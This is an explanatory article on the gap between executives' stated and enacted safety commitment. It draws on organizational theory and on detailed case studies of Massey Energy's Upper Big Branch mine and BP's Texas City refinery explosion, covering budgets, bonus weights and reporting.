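# Stated and Enacted Safety Commitment among Executives in Hazardous Industries

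## Stated and enacted commitment: the terms

Executives in hazardous industries such as coal mining, oil refining and offshore drilling often say that safety is their first priority. Stated commitment, also called espoused commitment, is what leaders say in speeches, policies, slogans and testimony about the priority of safety. Enacted commitment is the priority they actually give it when it competes with cost, output or speed.

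Stated and enacted commitment can differ widely within one company. In May 2010, six weeks after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine of the American coal producer Massey Energy, its chairman and chief executive, Don Blankenship, told a US Senate subcommittee that safety had been his number one priority since he joined the company's management. Two years earlier, according to a federal indictment that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Mine explosion indictment brings some solace to workers' families* (2014), he had ordered a manager at the mine to "run some coal" and added, "We'll worry about ventilation or other issues at an appropriate time." Ventilation keeps methane from building up underground.

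In this field, a mechanism is a standing arrangement that turns a leader's stated priority into action. It may be a budget, a measure, a pay rule, a reporting line or stop authority. Stop authority is the power to halt or delay work on safety grounds without the consent of those responsible for output.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described the general distinction between words and deeds in 1974. In a preface quoted on *M. D. Gall's home page*, they explain that they had been advising a project that trained school administrators and came to think that people struggle to learn new theories of action because older ones already determine what they do.

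In *Organizational learning II*, Argyris and Schön define a theory of action as a rule of the form "in situation S, to bring about consequence C, do A", together with the values that make C desirable and the assumptions that make A look effective. The espoused theory is the rule people give when they explain or justify their conduct, and the theory-in-use is the rule implicit in that conduct. For a mine section with too little air, the espoused theory might be that crews stop cutting until someone restores the airflow, because lives matter more than tonnage. An observer who saw crews keep cutting week after week would infer a different theory-in-use, which is that when air runs short, crews cut coal until an inspector arrives.

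An observer has to construct a theory-in-use from behavior, and more than one theory may fit. The crews might keep cutting because the foreman wants tonnage, or because nobody taught them to measure airflow. Argyris and Schön therefore treat each possible theory as a hypothesis to test against further observation.

Argyris and Schön apply the same idea to whole organizations, whose theories-in-use show in how they allocate resources, reward and punish performance, and promote people. Such a theory can outlast everyone who works under it, as in the US Army, which replaces all its personnel over fifty years while its practices of command, promotion and training may stay much the same. Argyris and Schön also observe that bosses may change often while the organization beneath them hardly changes, so a new chief executive who makes a safety pledge inherits a theory-in-use that the pledge does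 not alter.

The mismatch need not involve a lie. Members of an organization may be unable to describe what they do, or may find the gap too embarrassing to discuss. Argyris (1995), in *Action science and organizational learning*, adds that the theories governing people's actions unintentionally create defensive routines that inhibit learning.

The same terms apply to newer industries. An AI company's safety framework is a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It has the "in situation S, do A" form, and it remains an espoused theory until someone can observe what the company does when a model reaches one of those capabilities.

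### How workers infer the real priority

Workers construct theories-in-use too, since they need to know what their employer will reward. Dov Zohar, an organizational psychologist at the Technion in Israel, explains how they do this with the concept of safety climate, which is workers' shared perception of the priority that safety really has at their workplace. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, distinguish this from safety culture, the underlying and less conscious assumptions and values that guide behavior. They also distinguish it from a worker's own attitude to risk, since a cautious worker can accurately perceive that the company gives safety low priority.

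Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, begin with the fact that employees face many policies, procedures and practices, some of which are inconsistent with each other. Workers can't tell from an isolated rule which goal ranks higher. A factory may require guards on its machines and also require 400 units a shift, and it can mean both rules seriously. Workers watch the pattern of decisions when the two conflict. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or attend to them only when production allows, workers infer that safety ranks low and that speed is more likely to be rewarded, and they work accordingly. Supervisors don't have to announce these priorities for workers to infer them, but the practice has to be unequivocal and stable.

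The level of a safety climate is the priority workers think safety has, and its strength is how much they agree. A site where every supervisor always puts tonnage before safety has a low but strong climate.

The theory is awkward for chief executives because they are distant from the work. Top managers set policies and procedures, and supervisors turn them into instructions on the shift. Supervisors have discretion because no procedure covers every case and the demands on them conflict. They also control the consequences that workers feel soonest, such as praise, criticism and the allocation of jobs, while annual reviews and pay raises come late and are uncertain. Zohar and Luria expected people to give more weight to frequent and immediate consequences, and in their data company-level climate affected safety behavior entirely through the climate of the work group. A supervisor who tells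 a crew to skip a procedure whenever output falls behind can undo a policy that the chief executive wrote in good faith. More detailed procedures narrow supervisors' discretion, but they help only if they put safety first.

### Behavioral integrity

Zohar's theory concerns which goal takes priority, while Tony Simons of Cornell University studied whether managers do what they say. In *Behavioral Integrity*, Simons (2002) used the title term for the alignment employees perceive between a manager's words and deeds, including whether the manager keeps promises.

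In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013) applied the concept to hospital nurses and their supervisors. They note that talk and action can vary independently. A supervisor may emphasize safety but compromise it as soon as other demands arise, or hardly mention it but routinely work safely. Because a manager who openly scorned safety rules and broke them would also fit the literal definition, the researchers reserve "behavioral integrity for safety" for managers who state high safety values and live up to them. They expect this match to encourage people to follow procedures, because it leaves little doubt about which behavior the manager will reward. They also expect it to make people readier to admit mistakes and raise worries, because the manager's concern looks genuine.

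Behavioral integrity rests on perception, so it can differ from the facts. An executive who cancels a profitable job on safety grounds, in a meeting that no worker hears about, gains no behavioral integrity from it. The nurses in the study were judging head nurses whom they saw at work, but a refinery operator has much less evidence about a chief executive in another country and may judge mostly by what the local plant manager can afford.

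### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists study the gap between words and deeds at the level of the whole organization, and call it decoupling. The term covers both the separation of formal policies from daily practice and the separation of daily practice from its intended result.

The first kind goes back to 1977, when Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures reflect the expectations of surrounding institutions more than the demands of the work. An organization that adopts these structures gains legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. It also tends to loosen internal coordination and control, because close checking might expose how poorly the structures fit its actual activity. A company can thus satisfy regulators and investors with a safety manual and a vice president for safety while its foremen run the shift by other rules.

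In January 2010, for example, Bill Ross of Massey Coal Services wrote to the company's mine presidents and superintendents about its new program for eliminating hazards. He complained in *Hazard Elimination* (2010) that supervisors "show no signs of accepting" it. Inspectors had already issued 188 citations and orders in the first days of the year. At least one person inside the company wanted the program to work, but the supervisors who had to carry it out went on as before.

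Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed this literature in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) and found the usual understanding of decoupling too narrow. Pressure for accountability and transparency pushes organizations to align practice with policy, and many comply. They may still miss the goal because the practice does little to achieve it. This gap between means and ends is Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling.

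Some of Massey's safety practices also fit this description. The company introduced reflective clothing, protective boots, and seat belts on mining equipment. These measures guard against real injuries, but they do not ventilate a mine or keep coal dust from exploding.

The two kinds require different evidence. An investigator can detect the first by comparing the manual with what happens on shift. Detecting the second requires a causal account of the hazard and of what would prevent it, and where accidents are rare, a wrong account may go uncorrected for decades. Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a shift from asking whether companies carry out their programs to asking what the programs do for society and the environment.

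### Personal safety and process safety

In heavy industry, means and ends often fail to match because one concerns personal safety and the other process safety. Personal safety is the prevention of accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases that can kill many people at once. Gloves, handrails and careful driving improve personal safety, while process safety depends on things like sound pipes, working pressure relief, gas detection and, in a mine, ventilation and rock dust (crushed stone that miners spread to keep coal dust from burning).

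Companies usually track personal safety with the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses recordable under US workplace safety rules per 100 full-time workers a year. It equals recordable cases times 200,000, divided by hours worked. The 200,000 is the hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

A hypothetical plant illustrates why this rate reveals so little about explosions. With 1,000 full-time workers and a rate of 1.0, the plant records ten injuries a year. If managers halve the rate, the count falls to five, and the improvement shows within a year or two. Suppose that deferred maintenance also raises the plant's annual chance of a major explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The probability of five years without an explosion drops from about 95 percent to about 59 percent. The plant will still probably go five years without one, and its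 injury rate may fall the whole time. At BP's Texas City refinery, the injury rate had been falling before an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005.

A good process safety record is an equally poor indicator of falls and crashes, since a plant with excellent relief valves can still have icy stairs. The two records are not wholly independent, because some common causes, such as short staffing, may worsen both, but neither can substitute for the other.

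### Three questions and four combinations

"Is this company committed to safety?" combines three questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others. The first is whether the leader believes what he or she says. The second is whether the organization acts on it, which is the subject of Zohar's theory and of the first kind of decoupling. The third is whether the action addresses the right hazard, which it can fail to do because of the second kind of decoupling or because personal safety is confused with process safety.

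A leader may be sincere or insincere, and the mechanisms may be working or missing, which gives four combinations. Mechanisms count here as working only if they change decisions that bear on the hazard in question. They count as missing if they don't exist, if managers override them, or if they address some other hazard.

| Leader | Mechanisms | Evidence that would place a company here |
|---|---|---|
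| Sincere | Working | Private records match public statements; the leader accepts lost output without outside pressure; spending and stoppages follow known hazards |
| Sincere | Missing | The leader presses for safety in private too, but budgets, bonuses or reporting lines pull the other way, or warnings never arrive |
| Insincere | Working | The leader grumbles about safety costs or lobbies against rules, yet repairs and stoppages happen because law, contract or an independent officer requires them |
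| Insincere | Missing | Private orders contradict public pledges, and known hazards stay in place while production continues |

The second and fourth rows may feel the same to workers, and the plant may explode in both. The third row is less familiar but possible, because an owner indifferent to safety may still run a safe plant if somebody else has the power to shut it down.

Investigators can settle most questions about the mechanisms from budgets, maintenance logs, pay plans and records of stopped work. Sincerity is harder to observe, because a leader who does not care about safety has good reason to use the same words as one who does. Conduct does not settle the question either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separate policy from practice for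 different reasons. Where a company's responses arise locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap may be deliberate or may emerge without anyone intending it. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from the gap alone that a leader is hypocritical.

Even a criminal trial with access to internal memos may not settle what an executive valued. A jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety laws and acquitted him of the remaining charges, which included making false statements to securities regulators about Massey's safety compliance. The acquittals show only that the jury did not find those charges proved, not that he believed the statements. Some of the most direct evidence of his private views came from Chris Blanchard, who ran Upper Big Branch and had told a grand jury that Blankenship thought it cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines than to comply.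 *US v. Donald Blankenship* (Wynn, 2017), the appeals court's opinion upholding the conviction, records that Blanchard also denied under cross-examination that the two had conspired, and said that the government had threatened to prosecute him if he did not testify. The jury did not need to decide what Blankenship valued, because under the trial judge's instructions a supervisor acted willfully if he knowingly let a violation continue or acted with reckless disregard for whether one would occur.

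A costly signal is better evidence of belief. It is an act that shows commitment because someone without the commitment would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. An owner sends such a signal by closing a profitable section of a mine for a month to rebuild its ventilation, with no citation pending and no audience. The same closure on the day before an inspection is much weaker evidence, since an owner who cared only about fines might have ordered it too.

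## Budgets: BP and the Texas City refinery

Outsiders can check a company's budget because it leaves a record of what the company paid for and what it put off. The British oil company BP left an unusually full record at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). They could trace spending decisions from BP's head office in London to the unit that exploded.

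### The explosion of March 23, 2005

Texas City was the third-largest oil refinery in the United States. BP acquired it by merging with the American oil company Amoco at the end of 1998.

On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting the refinery's isomerization unit, which makes high-octane components for gasoline, after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The normal level in the tower was six and a half feet. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room indicator showed about eight feet and falling.

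Several instruments that could have revealed the error didn't work. The level transmitter had the wrong calibration, taken from data sheets that BP and Amoco had probably not updated since 1975. Worn parts had jammed a backup high-level alarm. Dirt covered the inside of the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye. Managers knew before the startup that the transmitter and sight glass were faulty, but went ahead without repairing them.

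When the tower overflowed, the pressure opened relief valves that discharged the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such releases. The drum's stack was open to the air. In a safer design, the drum leads to a flare, which burns flammable vapor before it can form a cloud. According to a press release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), about 7,600 gallons escaped from the stack in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near office trailers, some of which BP had placed within 121 feet of the drum.

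### BP's stated commitment

BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people", a phrase in the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). BP set up the panel after the explosion because the Chemical Safety Board urged it to. The panel is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker.

John Browne, BP's group chief executive, had also made a more specific promise. In 2000, the company's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents. That October, Browne told employees in a staff magazine article, "Take Action to put Safety First", that BP would learn the lessons of Grangemouth and other incidents.

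In 2004 three senior BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on what had gone wrong in Scotland. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they wrote that managers had focused too much on short-term cost reduction and that safety had been "unofficially sacrificed". They added that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions until they eventually stopped asking. The Board found that a number of BP managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons from Scotland. When Browne made his promise, BP's businesses were still working toward a cost target he had set the year before.

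### The 25 percent target

In 1999 Browne set goals for the merged company, including cutting the cash costs of BP's business units in 2001 by at least 25 percent from their 1998 level. He also set three-year targets for cutting $1.4 billion from refining and marketing worldwide. Each business unit, typically a single refinery, largely managed itself, and its leader decided how to meet the goals from London.

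The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gave two slightly different accounts of who ordered the cut. In its press release, the Board stated that Browne, the group chief executive, ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at BP's refineries. In the full report, it stated that Browne set the target for business units across the company, and that the chief executive of refining and marketing then took it to the refining executive committee, where he described it as a directive more than a loose target. Managers at each refinery chose what to cut.

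At least one of those managers, the leader of another BP refinery, considered a further 25 percent cut unsafe after years of cuts in the 1990s and refused to implement the target in full. His refusal is useful evidence because he made that judgment without the benefit of hindsight. It also suggests that a determined business unit leader could treat the directive as negotiable.

Managers at Texas City instead adopted a strategy, dated July 1999, to "aggressively drive costs out of the system" faster than other refiners. They cut maintenance, engineering, supervision and inspection staff, as well as fire drills, safety committee meetings and training courses. Fixed cash costs (those that do not vary with output, such as pay, training and routine maintenance) fell by 23.2 percent between 1998 and 1999. This brought the refinery close to Browne's target two years early.

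Over the same year, managers cut capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law by $33 million, or 45 percent, which implies a fall from about $73 million to about $40 million. The 23.2 percent figure covers routine running costs, which are a separate budget.

The decline began before the merger. The table compares the 1999 cuts with longer trends that BP's analysts calculated in 2002 and with a later increase. All the figures come from BP documents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites.

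| Spending at Texas City | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash costs | 1992 to 1999 | Down 52% |
| Total maintenance | 1992 to 1999 | Down 41% |
| All capital spending | 1992 to 2000 | Down 84% |
| Capital for safe operation and for health, safety and environment | 1992 to 2002 | Down 78% |
| Fixed cash costs | 1998 to 1999 | Down 23.2% |
| Capital for safe operation and legal compliance | 1998 to 1999 | Down 45% |
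| Total maintenance | 2003 to 2004 | Up 33% |

If BP calculated the two figures for fixed costs on the same basis, they allow a rough division of responsibility between Amoco and BP. For every $100 of fixed costs in 1992, the refinery had about $62.50 in 1998, Amoco's last year as owner, and $48 in 1999. Amoco therefore cut about $37.50 over six years, an average of about $6.25 a year, and BP cut another $14.50 in one year.

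### Warnings from 2002 to 2005

In 2002 a new director took charge of BP's sites in the area and observed that the refinery's infrastructure and equipment were "in complete decline". After consulting managers in London, the director ordered a study. It reported serious concerns about a possible major accident, since the site had had more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. The study recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also proposed a further study to work out what was needed for the process units, where the refining takes place, but BP never carried out that second study.

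BP's vice president for refining asked how the Texas City refinery had got into "such a poor state". Analysts who looked into his question finished in October 2002 and linked the refinery's problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. They added that people there accepted cost cuts without challenge, even when the integrity of the plant suffered. Eleven days before the date on their analysis, the vice president had warned refinery leaders that refining was in financial "crisis mode".

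The manager of the refinery's west plant, which included the isomerization unit, responded by telling supervisors to make several cuts, including holding no new training courses. He also told them not to compromise safety. Consistent with Zohar's theory of safety climate, supervisors had to work out for themselves which instruction ranked higher, and only the spending instruction included specific items.

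The same conflict continued through 2003. In August, refinery managers reviewed a five-year, $150 million program of infrastructure repairs, and in their presentation they attributed the site's "intolerable risk situation" to "culture" and "money". That month they also began a project to make the refinery more profitable, at the request of BP's refining executives. Texas City was contributing 10 percent of BP's refining profit but using 18 percent of the capital that BP's refineries needed for environmental and safety compliance. The project team looked for more than $30 million in capital cuts.

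In September 2003, auditors reported that the refinery's infrastructure and assets were in poor condition and that a "checkbook mentality" persisted across most of the site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board explains the phrase as meaning that budgets were too small to deal with the risks staff had identified, and that managers spent the money they had instead of asking for more. The size of the budget therefore determined how much risk the site accepted. BP responded to the finding about poor assets by pointing to measures in its 2005 budget, which was more than a year away.

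Three major accidents followed in 2004. In March a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million in damage. Workers had found the pipe thinning during a maintenance shutdown, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Accidents in May and September killed three workers.

Late that year BP's refining leadership gave the refinery a "challenge" to cut its 2005 budget by 25 percent. The 1999 target had applied to running costs, but the first 2005 budget documents applied the new cut to capital spending, including money for legal compliance and safe operation. The refinery's leader objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. In February 2005 his managers asked two visiting vice presidents to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget. The refinery had just made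 more than $1 billion in profit, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery.

The 2005 cut probably did little to cause the explosion, which came less than three months into the budget year, but it is still evidence of enacted commitment. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said BP had shared the audits and studies made since 2002 with executives in London and at least one member of its executive board, whom she did not name. BP's refining leaders therefore proposed the new cut after the company had been warned repeatedly about the old ones. The refinery's leader thought news of the cut had weakened workers' belief that managers were sincere about changing the site's culture, as Simons's concept of behavioral integrity would predict.

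### How the cuts affected the isomerization unit

Control room staffing is the clearest link between the 1999 target and the unit that exploded. A board operator monitors and controls a process unit through computer screens. In 1999 the refinery combined the board operator jobs for the isomerization unit and a neighboring unit into one. Managers later added a third unit to that job. BP's assessment was that running all three took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when operations were steady.

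A startup is harder than steady running because the operator must control more of the process by hand. BP staff who reviewed the merger of the two jobs in 1999 recommended a second board operator for startups, and another review team did the same in 2001. An experienced supervisor raised the point again in November 2004. On the day of the explosion, one operator was running the three units and the startup alone. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. His supervisor had left because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him.

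BP also cut training. Between 1998 and 2004, the budget of the training department that served Texas City and BP's nearby plants fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and its staff fell from 28 to eight. BP replaced much of the classroom teaching with computer-based courses, which the department's head described as a decision to minimize costs. These courses taught operators facts about the equipment but gave them little practice in diagnosing unusual events. BP did not train board operators in the hazards of overfilling a tower, or in how to compare the liquid entering a unit with the liquid leaving it.

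Simulators would have let operators practice handling a startup that went wrong. The training department had asked for them since 2000. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that the objection had always been the cost of buying them and keeping them current, and that BP could have bought several for every unit at Texas City with the money the accident would cost.

The refinery installed its blowdown drum system in the 1950s. Amoco's safety standards required the company to replace such drums with flares or closed systems whenever it made major modifications. But in 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million sewer and drainage project that would have eliminated the drums, and in 1997 it replaced the worn-out drum at the isomerization unit with a similar one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, had cited a similar system at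 the refinery as unsafe in 1992, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement.

In 2002, BP had its own opportunity to connect the isomerization unit to a flare. Engineers designing a flare for a new unit next door asked whether to make the line large enough to serve the isomerization unit too. The refinery's operations manager chose a smaller line, which would save $150,000, and told the engineers to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes his decision to financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulations.

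Later that year, an environmental project gave the refinery another chance to add a flare. The project team dropped the option because nobody had completed the required study of the unit's relief valves. Budget cuts had delayed the study by at least another year. In 2003, after the project's estimated cost had risen from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its scope to meeting a limit on benzene waste and canceled the work at the isomerization unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board determined that a flare system would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity.

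### Why maintenance spending rose

BP's record also contains an apparent counterexample. Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004. According to data from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, the site was spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. In July 2004 its managers told the visiting chief executive of refining and marketing that they aimed to close this 25 percent "gap" by spending less. An executive in London could have believed from these figures that the refinery had plenty of money for repairs.

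The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that a significant portion of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures, but did not say how much. Its supervisory investigator, Don Holmstrom, said in the press release that environmental requirements also accounted for much of the rise, and that BP still gave too little attention to preventive maintenance.

BP's documents support this explanation. The 2002 analysts found that spending had risen since 2000 mainly because of new energy and environmental projects and overruns on unplanned events. The superintendent responsible for the isomerization area blamed "numerous equipment failures" for exceeding his budget in 2004. A refinery that runs equipment until it breaks can spend heavily on maintenance while its condition gets worse, because emergency repairs and accident damage are expensive. Judging enacted commitment from a maintenance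 budget therefore requires knowing how much of the money went to inspection and repair before equipment failed.

### The dispute over cause

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's group executives impaired process safety at Texas City. It listed inadequate resources among the root causes of the explosion. When reporters asked Merritt whether the report came down to continued cost-cutting despite repeated red flags, she answered, "I think that summarizes it extremely well."

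BP disagreed. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a trade press article, company spokesman Neil Chapman said BP's own investigation of the accident had not identified funding and budget decisions as root causes.

Some of the physical evidence favors BP. Cleaning a sight glass costs little, and the outdated calibration data dated from long before the merger. Technicians had no written procedures for testing the unit's instruments, a management failure that a larger budget might not have corrected. BP put the trailers beside the unit mainly for convenience. It allowed the first one after a review by a team untrained in the company's method for judging a safe distance, then added nine more without review. If the trailers had been elsewhere, the same explosion might have killed far fewer people or nobody.

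The case against the cuts is strongest for staffing and training, where the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could connect the 1999 target to particular decisions. A second board operator might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower, and an operator who had practiced on a simulator might have recognized the symptoms. The case is also strong for the flare, although Amoco and the regulator share responsibility for it. This evidence supports the claim that the cuts removed several chances to stop or limit the accident, but it doesn't prove that the tower would have been safe under the 1998 budget.

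The Baker Panel considered the separate question of whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety-related assets or projects for budgetary reasons, but reported that it lacked enough information to reach a conclusion. It did find that BP had not always ensured adequate resources for process safety. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or duplicate the Chemical Safety Board's search for root causes, so its uncertainty about intent neither clears BP nor contradicts the Board.

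The flare decision of 2002 comes close to the kind of case the panel could not establish, because a manager turned down safer equipment partly to save money. But he was answering a question about the size of a pipe, and the Board's account does not establish that he was weighing the risk of an explosion. In the Board's press release, Holmstrom similarly criticized BP's executives because they "made spending cuts without assessing the safety impact of those decisions". If he was right, Browne could have meant what he wrote in the staff magazine and still set a target that made the refinery more dangerous.

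BP had a procedure, the management-of-change review, that might have exposed the conflict. In such a review, staff examine the hazards of a proposed change before making it. OSHA required these reviews for changes to equipment, chemicals and operating procedures. BP also reviewed staffing changes, though it often failed to act on the results. It did not formally review the safety effects of its budget cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA require companies to review budget cuts in the same way.

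## Measures, bonuses and reports at BP

BP's executives judged the Texas City refinery by the numbers they received, most of which measured injuries. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the visiting chief executive of refining and marketing that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". That year the refinery had 607 losses of containment, which are leaks and other escapes of material from the equipment that should hold it. According to figures BP gave the Baker Panel, it had 399 in 2002 and 493 in 2003.

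A rising count of leaks may partly reflect better reporting. The number of overdue equipment inspections at Texas City fell from 2,297 in 2001 to 1,641 in 2003, then rose to 1,788 in 2004. The accident losses were clearer evidence of a problem. In August 2004 the site's process safety manager told plant managers in a presentation that Texas City had suffered $136 million in process safety losses so far that year, more than 90 percent of the total for all BP's refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that the manager also said process safety was easy for managers to ignore because the accidents were severe but infrequent.

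### Why BP counted injuries

BP had understandable reasons to watch injury rates. US law requires employers to record injuries, oil companies compared their rates with each other, and BP's were better than the industry average and improving. BP's workers also usually died from causes other than explosions. In 2003, 70 percent of the deaths among its employees and contractors were related to driving, and Browne approved a company-wide driving standard the next year. The Baker Panel objected that BP had attended to almost nothing except personal safety, but it did not criticize the attention to personal safety itself.

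A manager and four coordinators at BP's Texas City refinery kept process safety figures on whether staff were inspecting equipment, testing relief valves and finishing the repairs they had promised. BP's company-wide safety policy required refineries to report deaths, injuries and illnesses to London, along with spills and chemical releases above thresholds chosen for their effect on the environment. It did not require them to report process safety figures like those kept at Texas City. The refinery also compared itself with competitors using data from Solomon Associates, which covered costs, staffing and energy use but included no specific measure of process safety.

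The refinery's main safety program had the same bias. Its managers claimed in 2001 that unsafe acts caused 90 percent of injuries at the site, and in 2004 they expanded a program in which employees watched people work and commented on hazards. Participants reported 48,000 observations that year. An observer might correct a worker's grip on a ladder, but observers did not typically look at management decisions or process safety, such as whether a tower's high-level alarm worked.

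### Performance contracts and the site bonus

BP linked pay to its measures in two ways. Executives and refinery managers had performance contracts, with weighted annual targets that affected their pay, and refinery managers passed similar targets down one or two levels. All BP employees at the refinery were also in a site bonus plan, the Variable Pay Plan. Refining executives in London approved its payouts.

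Financial results and cost reduction had the largest weight in the performance contracts. Health, safety and environmental measures together usually made up less than 20 percent. Before 2006, the only safety measure in the contract of the chief executive of refining and marketing was the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The Texas City manager's 2005 contract had targets for recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. The Baker Panel thought that only the oil spills were even arguably a measure of process safety.

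The site bonus was weighted more heavily toward cost, with "cost leadership" accounting for 50 percent of it and safety for 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which excludes fatalities, so the three deaths at Texas City in 2004 did not count against the bonus.

Under these weights, a manager with a hypothetical maximum site bonus of $10,000 could earn up to $5,000 for cost leadership, up to $1,000 for the injury rate, and up to $4,000 for other targets, such as keeping the process units available to run. This assumes that each part paid in proportion to the refinery's score on it, though BP's actual scoring may have differed.

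| What happens during the year | Cost payment | Safety payment | Change in bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers cut costs, and the cost score rises from half to full | +$2,500 | None | +$2,500 |
| Injuries rise, and the safety score falls from full to zero | None | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both happen | +$2,500 | −$1,000 | +$1,500 |
| Managers defer an inspection, and the equipment lasts the year | None, or a small gain | None | None, or a small gain |

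The manager comes out $1,500 ahead by cutting costs even if injuries rise so much that the refinery loses its whole safety payment. Deferring an inspection saves money, which counts toward the cost target, and may keep the unit running for more of the year, which improves availability. The manager loses only if the equipment fails before the year ends.

Raising the injury rate's share from 10 to 50 percent would have given BP's managers a strong reason to prevent falls, but it would not have solved this problem, because they would still have had no reason to inspect a relief valve.

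### The action items

In 2003, BP removed the closure rate for process safety action items from the bonus formula at its Texas City refinery, which created something close to an experiment on the bonus. These items are repairs, studies or changes of procedure that staff commit to after an audit, a hazard analysis or an accident investigation. The closure rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The site's process safety manager linked the fall to the removal of the measure.

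The timing fits the manager's explanation, and the manager was well placed to see why colleagues had stopped closing items. Comparing the refinery with itself also avoids the problem that refineries differ in age and equipment. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives no figures for a similar refinery that kept the measure, and much else changed at Texas City in those two years. BP reorganized the site and was pressing it to spend less, and three major accidents in 2004 probably added to the list of things to fix. The process safety manager also had a reason to favor this explanation, because it supported restoring a measure that gave the job more influence.

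The 95 percent figure may also have been too high. At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, auditors found in 2005 that staff had closed an item from the 2002 audit based on "intent of compliance", without doing the required tests. The Baker Panel found that staff at BP's refineries had also reported other items as closed before completing them, and thought this likely happened because nobody independent of the refinery checked. If staff at Texas City did the same while their pay depended on the measure, removing it may have reduced the number of items closed on paper more than the number of actual repairs.

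Texas City put action items back into the bonus in 2005, but the explosion that year changed too much else to isolate the effect of restoring them. Overdue inspections at the refinery fell from 1,788 to 133 in twelve months, and the explosion can explain that drop without the bonus. The action-item record therefore makes it plausible that the bonus affected what managers attended to, but it can't show how large the effect was.

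### What reached London

BP's safety policy required the leader of each refinery to report annually to Browne on safety performance. In practice, the reports went to the staff of the vice president for refining, who merged them into one document. Managers in refining and marketing then used that document to write a report for Browne. In the report for 2004, they described "real advancements" in health and safety performance but did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

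Merging the reports explains the missing figures for a single refinery, but not the omission of three deaths. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the same omission in the safety reports to BP's board of directors. In 2003 the company's central safety staff told a board committee that they would start monitoring overdue inspections and losses of containment. Their annual report to the committee the next year had no information on either.

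Some safety problems were never reported outside the refinery. The isomerization unit's blowdown system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Staff did not enter three of them in any BP database, and managers investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, liquid in the unit's tower rose above the level transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

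People at BP's Texas City refinery had reasons not to report mistakes and incidents. BP employees who investigated the March 2004 fire there concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes". One risk listed in the refinery's 2005 safety plan was that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

BP's refining executives nevertheless knew a good deal about the dangers at Texas City. In September 2004, a process safety presentation at a meeting of the company's refining leaders classed the refinery as high risk. In October, the refinery's leader met the chief executive of refining and marketing and the senior executive team, and showed them photographs of the workers who had died. He described the problem mainly as workers' casual attitude to rules and tolerance of personal risk, although two of the year's three major accidents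 were process safety accidents. He proposed stricter compliance and discipline for people who deliberately broke rules, and the executives approved this approach.

According to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is only one executive's account, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board does not describe what the intervention would have involved. But it is the most direct evidence that BP's executives based a decision on the injury rate rather than merely citing it in speeches.

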